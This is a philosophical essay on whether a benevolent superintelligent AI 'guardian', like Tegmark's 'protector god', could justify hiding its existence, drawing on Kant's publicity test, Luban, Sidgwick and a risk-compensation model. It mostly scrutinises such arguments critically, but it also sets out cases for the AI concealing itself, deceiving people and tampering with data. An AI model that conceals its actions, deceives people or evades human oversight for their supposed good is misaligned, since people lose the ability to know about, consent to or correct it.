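# Objection-dependent and effect-dependent reasons for keeping a benevolent policy secret

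## Two reasons a benevolent policy might need secrecy

In the 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve futures that might follow from the development of artificial intelligence. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises one of them, the "protector god", as a nearly omniscient and omnipotent AI that works to make people as happy as possible. It intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. In another future, the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good.

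The dictator and the protector god are both guardians, meaning superintelligent AIs (far more capable than any human) that protect humanity and mean well by it. The dictator is powerful, kind and publicly known, so the protector god needs a reason to hide beyond being powerful and kind.

The guardian might have two different reasons for secrecy. The first is that people who knew of it might try to switch it off, build a rival, or refuse to live under something they never chose. The second is that people might welcome the guardian but still lose something by knowing about it. Tegmark's scenario relies on the second reason. According to the study guide SuperSummary, the AI conceals itself to give humans a greater sense of freedom, and the problem is that this freedom is an illusion. If a population voted unanimously for the guardian and then forgot the vote, they would lose that sense of freedom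 as soon as someone reminded them, even though none of them had changed their mind about the guardian.

The difference matters because of the publicity test, an old idea in political philosophy that a policy is wrong if its makers could not openly avow it and still succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) traces the test to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1795 that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with being made public. A hidden guardian seems to fail the test whichever reason it has for hiding. But much of the test's intuitive appeal comes from cases where someone uses secrecy to carry out a policy that other people would have refused. It is much less obvious what is wrong with keeping a policy secret when everyone it affects would approve of it.

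### Two questions for sorting cases

Secrecy is objection-dependent when a policy needs it because people who learned of the policy would resist it. Secrecy is effect-dependent when a policy needs it because knowing of the policy would change people's conduct or experience and so destroy its benefit, even among people who approve. These labels are descriptive, not standard terms in the literature, but the contrast is not new. Kant mentions both "defeating my own purpose" and exciting "universal opposition" in his own explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

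Two questions separate the reasons. The approval question is whether disclosure would still destroy the benefit if everyone approved of the policy. The behaviour question is whether people would still object if they went on acting and feeling just as before. It includes feelings because some of the benefits at stake, such as a sense of freedom, are experiences. The answer to each question can be yes or no, whatever the answer to the other, so there are four combinations.

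A head teacher runs a fire drill without warning to find out how long the school takes to empty when nobody is ready. Staff, parents and pupils can all approve of such drills, but announcing the time would ruin the test because people would have their coats on. If the announcement didn't change how they left the building, hardly anyone would mind it. The secrecy is purely effect-dependent because it is needed only to stop people from changing their behaviour, not to avoid their objections.

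Suppose a water company secretly adds fluoride to the supply to protect people's teeth. The fluoride works equally well whether or not people know about it, so if everyone approved, the company could announce it without undermining the policy. But many customers would object that the company had dosed them without asking, a complaint unrelated to any change in their habits. If the company keeps quiet because it expects a campaign to stop the fluoridation, its secrecy is objection-dependent.

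Sometimes both reasons apply. A father tells his twelve-year-old daughter that she can cross the city alone by bus for the first time, then secretly follows in his car. Her confidence depends on believing that she managed by herself, so learning the truth would undermine it even if she thought he was right to follow. She might also resent being misled, regardless of the effect on her confidence.

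In the remaining case, people would not object to the policy and knowing about it would not change its effect, so it doesn't need to be secret. For example, if a hospital tests its back-up generator every Sunday night, patients would approve, and knowing about the tests would not change what they do. If the hospital tried to hide the tests, people would suspect it had some other reason for secrecy.

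For the protector god, as Tegmark describes it, the answer to the approval question is yes. People would probably disagree about the behaviour question. The philosopher Morgan Luck discusses an argument by Robert Sparrow about the hope that superintelligent machines will treat people as people treat their pets. Sparrow holds that this would be a bad outcome even if it were the best one available. Someone who agrees can object to the guardian without predicting that anybody will become lazy, reckless or sad, since the complaint is about where humans stand in relation to the machine. To people who think this way, the guardian resembles the father in the car behind the bus, while to people who would be content with a guardian's care, it is closer to the fire drill. The second version is purer and harder for a defender of publicity to answer, because nobody's opposition to the policy adds to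 the case against hiding it.

One complication is that people can feel bad for either reason. A person who learns of the guardian may be miserable because she thinks it has no right to rule her, in which case her distress would vanish if she came to approve. Or she may approve entirely and still be miserable because her own projects have lost their appeal. Only the second kind of misery counts towards effect-dependent secrecy, and a survey that measured only unhappiness would not distinguish it from the first.

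The other complication is the guardian's power. A yes on the behaviour question shows that people would object, but not that the policy needs secrecy, since their objection might achieve nothing. The water company has to worry about a campaign, but an almost omnipotent AI does not, or not in the same way. The AI would have an objection-dependent reason for secrecy only if it were disposed to give way when people refused, or if overcoming their resistance would require things that a well-meaning guardian wants to avoid. So the more powerful the guardian is, the more its case for secrecy has to rest on effect-dependent reasons.

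### Whether disclosure really destroys the benefit

The answer to the approval question depends partly on facts, and confident guesses about them can be wrong. The most convenient evidence concerns nudges, which are ways of laying out choices that steer people without forbidding anything. For instance, a school cafeteria might put the healthy food early in the line, where pupils are more likely to take it. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, held that such techniques "work best in the dark", so a notice explaining the arrangement would weaken its effect.

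*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments that have since tested such notices, and finds that telling people about a nudge mostly left its influence on their choices intact. Most of the experiments used defaults, where an option applies unless the chooser changes it. Among those with real stakes, only one found that disclosure weakened the default. In that experiment, the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. A few disclosure messages increased compliance.

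This evidence for openness is weaker than it looks. In several of the studies, only about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice comprehension questions, so many of the supposedly informed participants may not have known much. Some of the uninformed participants may have noticed the default on their own, as 71% of students did in an experiment Michaelsen cites. If the two groups differed little in what they understood, it is unsurprising that the studies found no difference in what they chose. A preselected box on a form is also a far smaller intervention than a superintelligence that runs the world. The studies establish only that the claim that a policy must be secret to work needs evidence, and someone who makes that claim for a hidden guardian has not yet supplied any.

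In one experiment in the review, which used an imaginary apartment purchase, disclosing the default reduced people's choices of luxury amenities but not of environmentally friendly ones. If knowing about a default were enough to weaken it, both should have dropped. The pattern fits better with people resisting an aim they did not share, which would make the reason for secrecy objection-dependent rather than effect-dependent. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from a single experiment with nothing at stake, but it shows how one kind of reason for a policy's failure on disclosure can be mistaken for the other.

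### What a guardian can hide, and how

Secrecy can be partial. A guardian might hide its existence. It might let people know it exists but hide its rules, such as which disasters it will prevent and which it will let happen. It might hide its purpose, so that people take it for a weather service or a bank. Or it might publish all of this and hide only when and where it acts, as the head teacher does with the fire drill.

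These differ in what people can still do about the secret. In *Deep Secrecy*, the law professor David Pozen calls a government secret deep when a small group of officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, and shallow when members of the public know that officials are withholding particular items. He treats these as the ends of a continuum. People who face a shallow secret can argue about whether it should exist, vote on it, or demand that somebody they trust inspect it. A guardian that hides its existence keeps a deep secret. So does a guardian that everybody knows about but that operates behind a false purpose, because people who think they know what it is for have no reason to ask. Rules, times and places can all be shallow secrets.

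Bovens also distinguishes between announcing a type of interference and revealing each instance of it. A government could announce that it will use subliminal images, flashed too briefly for anyone to notice, to make people eat more carrots. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, reject this even with the announcement, because nobody could monitor what the government then did. Bovens thinks the cafeteria is different because a watchful pupil can see how the food is arranged and work out why. He requires only that people be able to spot each instance in principle, so the cafeteria doesn't need a notice beside the food. An openly acknowledged guardian might still fail this requirement. If its interventions look like luck, people who know it exists still can't tell what it has done, just as viewers who agreed to the carrot images couldn't check whether the government was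 also flashing campaign advertisements.

The distinctions also limit what an argument from effects can justify. If people would stay careful as long as they did not know which accidents the guardian prevents, the need to keep them careful is a reason to hide the guardian's rules but not its existence. The protector god, however, aims to preserve people's feeling of control over events. Someone who knows that an AI guides events will probably feel less in control of them even if she has no idea when or how it acts, so preserving that feeling seems to require hiding the AI's existence, or at least keeping it in serious doubt.

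A guardian can hide something by staying silent or by getting people to believe something false. American freedom-of-information law has a well-developed form of silence, the Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. This is useful when even the reason for refusing would reveal what the document contains. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a state that answers this way does not deny that it sometimes acts on secret grounds, and citizens can openly debate which grounds are legitimate. The same entry takes a contrasting hypothetical case from the philosopher David Luban, in which the courts' real goal is to keep the peace, and the policy relies on letting people falsely believe that the goal is justice because this makes them accept verdicts more readily.

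Luban's courts can cultivate a false belief without saying anything untrue, by keeping quiet at the right moments, which suggests that a simple division between silence and lying is inadequate. A guardian would be under pressure to deceive outright. Silence is enough while nobody suspects anything, but once an astronomer notices that an asteroid has changed course for no apparent reason, the guardian has to let her find out, tamper with her data, or supply a false explanation. A permanent Glomar response, publicly refusing to say whether there is a guardian, would not help much because it would alert people to a serious possibility that one exists. Either reason for secrecy can lead to silence or deception, and someone who accepts a guardian's silence need not accept forged data.

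### Three effects, and the different problem of evasion

Writers who defend hiding a benevolent protector can appeal to three effects of knowing about it. The first is passivity. People who know that someone will rescue them may stop solving problems for themselves. The second is risk compensation, which means taking less care because you believe you are better protected. The third is lost meaning, where people keep trying but no longer feel that their efforts matter, since the outcome was safe anyway.

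Help can make people passive whether or not it is disclosed. Bovens worries that repeated nudging may lead to "infantilisation", where people take less responsibility for their own welfare, though he leaves it as an open empirical question whether this happens. Someone who is always shielded from the consequences of her mistakes may grow careless without knowing that she is shielded. Secrecy does not prevent passivity that comes from the protection itself, so only passivity that comes from knowing about the protection can count as a reason for secrecy.

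All three effects concern the people whom the policy protects, unlike the most familiar excuse for official secrecy, which is that wrongdoers would use the information to escape. If police announced the date of a raid, for example, the gang would leave beforehand. The gang certainly opposes the raid, but people can also evade a policy they approve of. A driver may sincerely support speed cameras and still brake only where she knows there is one. Publishing a map of the cameras would be unsafe even if everyone approved of them, so by the approval question alone this secrecy would count as effect-dependent.

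Evasion is different because people use their knowledge of the policy to do what it legitimately forbids, as the driver does. A person who learns of a guardian and then gives up a career in disaster prevention, takes up free climbing or finds her work pointless has broken no rule. She has responded, perhaps quite sensibly, to a true belief. A guardian could have reasons of both sorts for secrecy. It might hide its methods from someone who plans to release a pathogen and hide its existence from everyone else for the sake of their morale. The first secret is easy to defend, but that defence does not extend to the second, because everyone else has done nothing to forfeit the information.

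## What Kant's publicity test condemns, and on what grounds

Kant set out his publicity test in the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), a short work on how states could end war permanently. He held that justice "can only be thought of as publicly proclaimable" and wanted a quick way to identify politicians whose plans failed this requirement. In David Colclasure's translation (*Toward Perpetual Peace and Other Writings on Politics, Peace, and History*, 2006), the test is that actions "that affect the rights of other human beings" are unjust if their maxims are "incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "break a treaty whenever keeping it becomes a disadvantage".

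Kant's test applies only to actions that affect other people's rights. A guardian that only deflected asteroids might not affect anyone's rights, but one that arranged people's careers and elections so that they felt in control probably would. Good intentions would not exempt it, because Kant calls philanthropy a conditional duty and respect for rights an absolute one. He says that people must be certain they have not violated anyone's rights before they give themselves up to "the sweet feeling of beneficence". Kant describes the test as "an experiment of pure reason", which an official can carry out alone, without announcing anything, by imagining what would happen if the maxim became public.

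### The self-defeat clause and the opposition clause

Kant explains what he means by incompatibility in one long sentence that runs two ideas together. The self-defeat clause describes a maxim that a person cannot utter "without thereby thwarting my own aim". The opposition clause describes a maxim that a person cannot admit to without "provoking the resistance of all others to my plan". A maxim is self-frustrating when announcing it would defeat its own purpose, by whatever route. Everybody's resistance is one possible route and a change in people's habits is another, so a maxim can fit the self-defeat clause without fitting the opposition clause. The argument from there to injustice goes roughly like this:

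1. If the agent announced the maxim, the plan would fail.
2. It would fail because everyone else would oppose it.
3. Anyone could predict this opposition without knowing who the other people are, so it cannot come from their particular interests, tastes or rivalries.
4. Only a threat of injustice to everyone could provoke opposition of that kind.
5. So the maxim is unjust.

Kant infers that a plan is unjust from the universal opposition it would provoke if made public, since he thinks only injustice could explain that opposition. This inference holds even if the agent is strong enough to succeed anyway, so it does not depend on the plan's failure. But if publicity would make the plan fail without anybody opposing it, there is no opposition for injustice to explain. For example, a head teacher who announces the time of a fire drill spoils it, but parents who approved of fire drills still approve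 of them.

The German wording supports this reading. *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations* (Novak, 2025) prints the original sentence, in which *und* ("and") joins the clause about opposition to what comes before it, so Kant is talking about maxims that have both features. English translations make this less clear. Colclasure's has a series of "if"s, which a reader could take as alternatives, and M. Campbell Smith's 1903 translation begins with "there is something wrong in a maxim", words that have no counterpart in the German.

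Novak also quotes a formula from Kant's preparatory drafts that is some evidence for a broader principle. It says that anything a person cannot announce "without thereby making it impossible to act on the maxim" conflicts with public law. That would condemn every self-frustrating maxim, whether or not anyone objects to it. So Kant considered the broader principle, but he gave no separate argument for it in his published explanation. The principle would also be in some tension with his view, in another work, that people are morally better off for not knowing God with certainty.

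*The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* (2009), a series of blog posts on Kant's politics, also separates the two ideas. It doubts that needing secrecy could by itself make a maxim unjust, since armies need secret agents. It treats the appeal to universal opposition as a different argument, which does not rest on secrecy alone.

### Rebels, conquerors and treaty-breakers

If Kant's argument needs universal opposition, his examples ought to contain it. Mostly they don't.

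Kant thinks rebellion is unjust even against a tyrant, though he grants that the tyrant has injured the people's rights and that dethroning him would do him no wrong. He imagines a people founding a state and openly reserving the right to use force against its head in certain cases. They would be claiming a lawful power over him, so he would not really be the head, and without a head there would be no state. They could achieve their aim of founding a state only by concealing the maxim of rebellion, so Kant concludes that the maxim is unjust.

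On Kant's view, founders who announce a right to rebel fail to create a state, even if nobody objects, including the prospective ruler, and nobody's habits change. The announcement directly contradicts their aim, but only on two assumptions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry identifies: that a ruler must have absolute power and that no state can exist without such a ruler. Someone who thinks that a constitution can divide power has no reason to accept either. A more practical version of the argument is that rebels who declare their intentions get crushed, but *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* points out that this shows only that they have put themselves in danger.

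Kant then considers a large state whose territory is divided by a small one, and asks whether it may annex the small state if it needs the land. The large state could not declare this maxim in advance, he says, because either the smaller states would ally early on or other powerful states would fight over the booty. Both groups would oppose the large state, but the small states would be defending themselves against what the maxim would do to them, while the powerful states would want the land. If a burglar can't announce his plans because other burglars would get to the house first, his need for secrecy doesn't show whether burglary is wrong. Kant treats both outcomes as signs of injustice, although his argument supports only the inference from the small states' alliance.

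Kant's case of the broken treaty fits the argument best. A ruler makes a promise as sovereign and later evades it by claiming to be a mere official who answers to the state. If the ruler avowed this in advance, every other state would keep away or join with others to resist, all for the same reason, since any of them might be the next to rely on a worthless promise. The case of pre-emption fits much less well. Some weak states plan to attack a growing neighbour that has not harmed them, and if they said so, the neighbour would strike first. Announcing the plan would provoke only that one opponent, yet Kant writes that the maxim "thwarts its own aim and is therefore unjust".

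So Kant's practice is looser than his argument. If we followed his practice, we would condemn a hidden guardian as soon as we learned that it couldn't go public, but to follow his argument we would first need to know whether anybody would object.

### Irresistible power and the police raid

In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Axel Gosseries and Tom Parr object that some unjust maxims pass the test and some just ones fail it.

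The unjust maxims that pass the publicity test are those of powerful agents. Kant says that the head of a state, unlike the rebels, can announce that he will kill the ringleaders of any revolt, because nobody can resist him and the announcement will not thwart his aim. Gosseries and Parr infer that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims will pass. Similarly, a large state that is confident nobody will come to its neighbour's aid can announce that it will annex the neighbour and then do so.

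Kant anticipated that a powerful tyrant could pass the test. He says that a maxim's compatibility with publicity does not make it just, since "whoever has decisive authority need not make a secret of his maxims". He offers the test only as a way to detect injustice, so a tyrant who passes does not refute it. But the result is uncomfortable when applied to a superintelligence. A guardian that ruled openly by terror could publish its rules and pass. The protector god fails because its gentler policy depends on people feeling in control of their lives, and no amount of force can make them feel that way.

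*The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* tries to resolve the difficulty with a second principle, which Kant states at the end of the appendix and Gosseries doesn't discuss. According to this principle, maxims that need publicity in order to succeed agree with both right and politics. A government guarantee on bank deposits, for example, prevents a bank run only if depositors have heard of it. Kant reasons that a policy that works by dispelling people's mistrust must be in harmony with their rights. But a threat of execution also deters only those who have heard it, so the despot's maxim seems to need publicity too. Kant postponed explaining the principle and, as Novak notes, never returned to it. In any case, the principle doesn't imply that a policy is unjust if it can succeed without publicity.

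The police raid is the more damaging objection because Kant does claim that failing the test is enough to make a maxim unjust. Gosseries and Parr use the example of a surprise raid on a local mafia, which would be useless if the police announced the day. The maxim is self-frustrating, but hardly anyone would call the raid unjust, and they think that even an ideally rational observer would not.

*The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* calls this example "somewhat artful" because it writes the date into the maxim, whereas Kant's conquering state says nothing about when it will invade. If the police announced only that they were going to raid the mafia, the gangsters might become more cautious and commit fewer brazen crimes, which would suit the police. This is a fair reply about raids, but it makes the verdict depend on how generally the maxim is stated. It also helps little with the protector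 god, which has to hide that it exists, not just when it will act. The posts concede that the reply doesn't solve the deeper problem of explaining what publicity has to do with justice.

The opposition argument handles the raid without any of this. The mafiosi would resist because they want to keep extorting money, but most people would not. Opposition is therefore not universal, and Kant's inference does not apply. The raid is a counterexample only to the idea that self-frustration is enough to condemn a policy.

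### Luban's repair

David Luban's chapter *The Publicity Principle* (1996) defends Kant's test as part of a wider argument against the view, going back to Plato, that governments need noble lies to secure their citizens' loyalty. Luban restates the test as a question officials can ask themselves, which Novak quotes: could I "still get away with this" if people knew what I was doing and why? The phrase "get away with" usually implies that the speaker expects somebody to stop them.

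The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity* record that someone asked Luban why self-frustration alone should count as a moral objection to a maxim. Gosseries and Parr report his answer that self-frustration is a sign of injustice only if whatever frustrates the policy rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. If people would distrust a doctrine merely because it is complicated or demanding, its failure in public is very little evidence of whether it is just.

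This repair handles the cases so far. The mafiosi have no justifiable ground for escaping, so the police may keep the date secret. Unlike the rival conquerors, the small states have a justifiable ground for uniting against a conqueror. The repair also explains why failing Kant's test matters, since a policy that would fail if disclosed may do so because other people have a good case against it.

The test is harder to apply to a hidden guardian. Suppose people who learned of the guardian would try to switch it off because nobody had asked whether they wanted to live under it. Their objection is moral, so the guardian's inability to go public counts against it. That inability would not count against it if the only people who would interfere were a gang hoping to seize its powers. A real population would contain both groups, and under the words "at least partly", a handful of principled objectors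 seems enough to discredit a secret that the guardian keeps mainly because of the gang. It would be more sensible to ask whether the guardian could go public if the gang did not exist.

Honest mistakes are a harder case. People might fight the guardian because they reasonably suspect malice in a superintelligence that has been hiding from them. Their resistance would be justifiable given what they knew, but it would not show that the guardian was acting unjustly. Luban's condition, as Gosseries and Parr state it, does not settle whether the grounds must be good given people's evidence or given the facts. Judging them by the facts is better for detecting injustice, but judging them by the evidence is easier, since outsiders can examine that evidence and may be unable to check the guardian's intentions.

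Carelessness brings out another ambiguity in "morally justifiable". Suppose a climber learns that the guardian catches people who fall, and she starts leaving her rope at home. Her ground is morally justifiable in one sense, because if falls no longer kill anybody, she does nothing wrong by climbing without a rope. But pupils who put their coats on before an announced fire drill do nothing wrong either, so if blameless conduct were enough, Luban's repair would condemn fire drills. The condition must therefore require that people have a moral ground *against the policy*. The climber has no such ground, and may strongly approve of the policy.

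Passivity also usually involves no complaint against the guardian. An epidemiologist who retrains as a pastry cook because the guardian now handles epidemics has none, and people who simply welcome an excuse to do less resemble the public that dislikes a demanding doctrine. But suppose people stop voting because elections no longer decide anything important. They look apathetic because they don't protest or sabotage anything, but part of their reason is that they have lost authority over their common affairs, which is a ground for complaint against the guardian. Under Luban's repair, their withdrawal should therefore count in the same way as resistance.

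I find the verdict least clear for loss of meaning.

Whether a person has a moral complaint against the guardian depends on what exactly she minds. Suppose an engineer has spent thirty years building flood defences and then learns that the guardian would never have let a flood reach the city. She may feel that her work was pointless, which is sad but is not a moral ground against the guardian. Or she may feel that the guardian made a fool of her by letting her give thirty years to something it knew to be unnecessary. That is a moral complaint, but it is about the hiding. Kant's conqueror has to imagine declaring his maxim in advance. If the guardian had declared its policy in advance, the engineer could not have said that it fooled her, though she might still have seen no point in flood defences. Her anger at being deceived therefore can't explain why the guardian needed secrecy in the first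 place.

She might also think that nobody had the right to impose on her a world in which so little depends on human effort. This is a moral objection, and it would remain even if the policy were announced in advance. It may feel to her very much like the sadness of pointless work, and she may not know which of the two is troubling her, although they lead to opposite verdicts under Luban's repair.

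Passing the repaired test removes only one piece of evidence against a secret. The guardian's failure to survive disclosure no longer suggests that its policy is unjust, but the secrecy could still be wrong for another reason, such as the lies needed to maintain it.

### Sidgwick on lying and celibacy

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who judged conduct by its effect on the general happiness, had already described a kind of secrecy that doesn't depend on opposition. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he discusses acts that are harmless or useful as long as only a few people do them. His main examples are lying and celibacy. An occasional lie or an unmarried life may do good, but if everybody lied, nobody could believe anything, and a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy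 notes).

Sidgwick thinks that society can safely announce that celibacy is permissible, because most people want to marry and will still want to when they learn that they needn't. Lying is different because a moral feeling restrains it, and that feeling depends partly on the belief that lying is wrong. Once people generally accept that useful lies are legitimate, Sidgwick says in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sentiment against lying "must be expected to decay and vanish". So a utilitarian may have to keep quiet about the exceptions to the rule against lying.

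A person can agree completely that it is right to lie to save a life and still go on to tell more lies, for worse reasons, than she did before. Gosseries and Parr suggest several ways this might happen. People might misjudge which cases the exception covers, or waste time working out what to do. They might also lose confidence in a morality with so many exceptions. That loss of confidence is closer to an objection, although it is the kind that Luban's repair discounts.

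In a passage reprinted in the teaching handout *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, Sidgwick tells the utilitarian to consider how far "advice or example" would influence people to whom it would be dangerous. He concludes that it can be right to recommend in private what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He adds that this conclusion should itself stay fairly secret, a step philosophers still argue about.

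The comparison with celibacy shows that the need for secrecy depends on a fact about people. Both practices would be disastrous if they became universal, but they differ in whether what keeps them rare would continue to do so after an announcement. Sidgwick also did not assume that disclosure always spoils a deception. He points out in his *Methods of Ethics* that a skilful advocate can persuade jurors that he sincerely believes in his client's innocence, even though they know he has a duty to make the best of the client's case.

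A guardian would have to ask the same question about caution. If people are careful mainly because injury hurts, their caution may be like the wish to marry, and announcing the policy would do little harm. If they are careful mainly because they believe nobody will save them, their caution is more like the feeling against lying.

### A public that judges and a public that acts

Another difference, according to Gosseries and Parr, is that Kant's ideal public seems to act only as a judge, whereas Sidgwick treats his community of utilitarians as actors whose understanding of the rules will affect what they do.

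An ideal public is an imagined audience of rational, informed people whose judgment determines whether a policy passes the test. Davis, quoted in the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, describes it as made up of agents who "demand nothing more than action which respects the right of humanity". An earlier version of the entry argued that Kant's talk of "necessary" opposition hardly makes sense with any other public. Real publics include people who are prejudiced, badly informed or in someone's pay, so they can oppose a just policy or support an unjust one.

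People who only judge a policy can know everything about it without spoiling it. A committee that reviews the school's fire drills can see the whole timetable, because its members won't be in the building when the alarm goes off. The pupils can't see it without spoiling the drills, however sensible they are. Effect-dependent secrecy covers policies that a judging public could approve, but that would fail if the actual public, which has to act, found out about them. When secrecy is objection-dependent, the policy fails with both publics if the objections are good, but only with the actual public if they rest on prejudice.

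Reading Kant's public as an ideal judge protects his argument from counterexamples involving prejudice and police raids. But Gosseries and Parr point out that the idea of a self-frustrating maxim, on which all his political examples rely, no longer applies once the public is ideal. A judge delivers a verdict and does nothing to thwart anyone's plan. The test then amounts to asking whether rational, informed people would accept the policy, and it is hard to see what publicity adds to that question.

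Someone might try to combine the two roles by asking how an ideal public would act. Sidgwick expected much of the need for secrecy to disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians, since they would lie only when lying was for the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adrian Piper disagrees. Piper argues that everyone in such a community would know that any promise might give way to a calculation of consequences. So even if nobody was foolish or selfish, people could not predict what others would do and would find it hard to coordinate.

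The effects of knowing about a guardian look more like Piper's case than Sidgwick's. A perfectly rational climber has less reason to carry a rope if she knows that something will catch her, and an equally rational epidemiologist has less reason to study epidemics. Making people wiser would not remove these effects, so a guardian could hide because of them without assuming that people are stupid, and so avoid a common complaint about noble lies. But if the climber is rational and the guardian catches everyone who falls, it may not matter that she leaves her rope at home, and then her leaving it gives the guardian no reason to hide.

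## When people take less care because they know they are protected

A climber who leaves her rope at home because she knows that something will catch her is compensating for a lower risk. In *Risk-Taking and Rulemaking* (2013), Kristen Underhill traces the theory of risk compensation to Gerald Wilde, who proposed in the 1970s that people accept a certain level of risk in return for what an activity offers them. They take more care when they feel less safe than that, and more risk when they feel safer and have something to gain by being bolder. The process works like a thermostat, except that it responds to people's perception of danger, which may be wrong.

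In an extreme version of the theory, people always return to the same level of risk, so safety measures achieve nothing. Underhill reports that this version is now out of favour, but it still causes confusion. *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study of HIV-prevention drugs, defines the term as a complete offset. Anyone who uses that definition can truthfully report no risk compensation even when people have become much less careful. Underhill uses a looser definition, which counts any loss of care.

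In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described people "using up" extra safety through riskier actions. Underhill lists Hedlund's four conditions for this: people must notice the safety measure, feel safer because of it, have some reason to take more risk, and be free to change what they do. Koller and Hoffrage (2015), in *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, illustrate the first condition with two parts of a car: better brakes encourage people to drive faster, but a shatterproof windscreen does not.

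So only protection that people believe they have can make them careless. Underhill remarks that health measures "might help us more if we had no idea we were getting them", and *Perceived risk and behavioural feedback* recommends that a safety programme raise people's actual safety as much as possible while changing their sense of danger as little as possible. A hidden guardian would follow this advice perfectly. The windscreen works unnoticed without being secret, because anyone can look it up but hardly anybody does. A superintelligence that prevents disasters would probably attract too much interest to go unnoticed in this way, so it would have to hide.

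### Moral hazard and the Samaritan's dilemma

Insurers face a similar problem, called moral hazard, in which insured people tend to take fewer precautions against the losses their insurance covers. Fire insurance makes a house fire cheaper for the householder, so she has less reason to check the wiring. The effect doesn't always appear. Underhill notes that when Oregon gave out health insurance by lottery, the winners used more health care and became healthier, and economists found no sign that they smoked more.

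Fire insurers object to moral hazard because they pay for the resulting fires and pass the cost on to other customers. A guardian that could put out any fire using almost no resources would not have this reason to object. If rescuing careless people used up resources that others needed, their carelessness would harm those others. But that is a different argument for secrecy from the claim that carelessness is bad for the careless people themselves.

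The economist James Buchanan, in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025), looked at the problem from the helper's side. A simple version of his dilemma has a man who can help his neighbour or refuse, and a neighbour who can work or idle. The man would most like to help a neighbour who works. Failing that, he would rather help an idle neighbour than help nobody, and the outcome he likes least is an idle neighbour without help. The neighbour would most like to have help and idle. His next choice is to have help and work, then to work without help, and he too likes idleness without help least. The rest follows in steps:

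1. Whatever the neighbour does, the man prefers to help.
2. The neighbour can see this, so he expects help either way.
3. Since he expects help either way, he idles.
4. The man helps an idle neighbour, which is only his second choice.

The man could do better by helping only if the neighbour works, but he would have to be willing to refuse if the neighbour doesn't, even though refusing would then hurt them both. An article on Buchanan at ProMarket, an economics site, calls this willingness "strategic courage".

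If the man could help in secret, he would not need that courage. He could leave money where his neighbour would take it for luck. The neighbour, expecting no help, would go to work and get the help as well. The man would then have his favourite outcome, but the neighbour would have his second choice instead of his first.

A well-meaning guardian may not have this problem. *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, which reworks Buchanan's model, finds that altruism alone does not produce the dilemma. The helper must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing back. A guardian that cared only about how people's lives went would not mind their idling if they were better off for it. Buchanan also worried about how compassion affects an orderly and productive society, which is again a worry about harm to other people.

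### What hiding costs the person it protects

A small model helps show who gains and loses when a guardian hides. Let *e* be the amount of care a person takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). Her burden from taking care, in effort, time and missed pleasure, is 125*e*²/2, so each extra bit of care adds more to it than the last. She has an accident with probability 1 − *e*. Her loss from an accident is 100 without a guardian and 10 with one, because the guardian averts 90% of the loss.

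How much care she takes depends on the share of the loss that she *believes* the guardian averts. Call this share *b*. She expects an accident to cost her 100(1 − *b*), so she tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

125*e*²/2 + (1 − *e*) × 100(1 − *b*)

A little more care costs her 125*e* per unit and saves her 100(1 − *b*) per unit. She stops adding care when the two are equal, at *e* = 0.8(1 − *b*). This formula does not include the guardian's real power, so if she has never heard of a guardian, *b* is 0 and her level of care is 0.8, whether or not one exists. If she knows the truth, *b* is 0.9 and her care falls to 0.08.

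| | Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss from accidents | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 0.8 | 40 | 20% | 20 | 60 |
| Hidden guardian | 0.8 | 40 | 20% | 2 | 42 |
| Open guardian | 0.08 | 0.4 | 92% | 9.2 | 9.6 |

The person is much better off with the open guardian than with the hidden one, because she no longer spends 40 on precautions that have become almost pointless. Somebody who counted only accidents would think the open guardian a disaster, since it leads to more than four times as many, and would still prefer the hidden one after counting the losses from those accidents instead. The hidden guardian saves her 18 in losses and the open one saves her 10.8, because her carelessness cancels 40% of the protection.

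Other numbers would change the size of the gap but not which option is better. Someone who knows about the guardian can still take as much care as before, at a total cost of 42, so if she does something else, it is because she prefers the result. As long as she understands her situation and bears all the consequences herself, hiding the guardian cannot make her better off. Underhill makes the same argument about medicines, describing risk compensation as a "presumptively rational mechanism for value conversion". A driver with a seat belt trades some of her extra safety for getting home sooner, and it is hard to see why anyone should stop her for her own good.

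A person can therefore welcome the guardian and still have a complaint about its hiding, which leaves her 32.4 worse off in this example. Defending concealment as a way to keep people careful requires a reason that the example leaves out. Carelessness might harm other people, careless people might misjudge how safe they are, or taking care might have value beyond preventing accidents.

### Whether harm to others or mistakes could justify hiding

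Suppose each accident also costs other people *D*, as when a falling climber lands on someone, and that the climber ignores this when she decides how careful to be. The total cost to everyone is 42 + 0.2*D* with a hidden guardian and 9.6 + 0.92*D* with an open one. Hiding the guardian is better overall when *D* is more than 45, nearly half of what an unprotected accident would cost the climber herself. When *D* is more than 70, an open guardian is worse overall than having no guardian.

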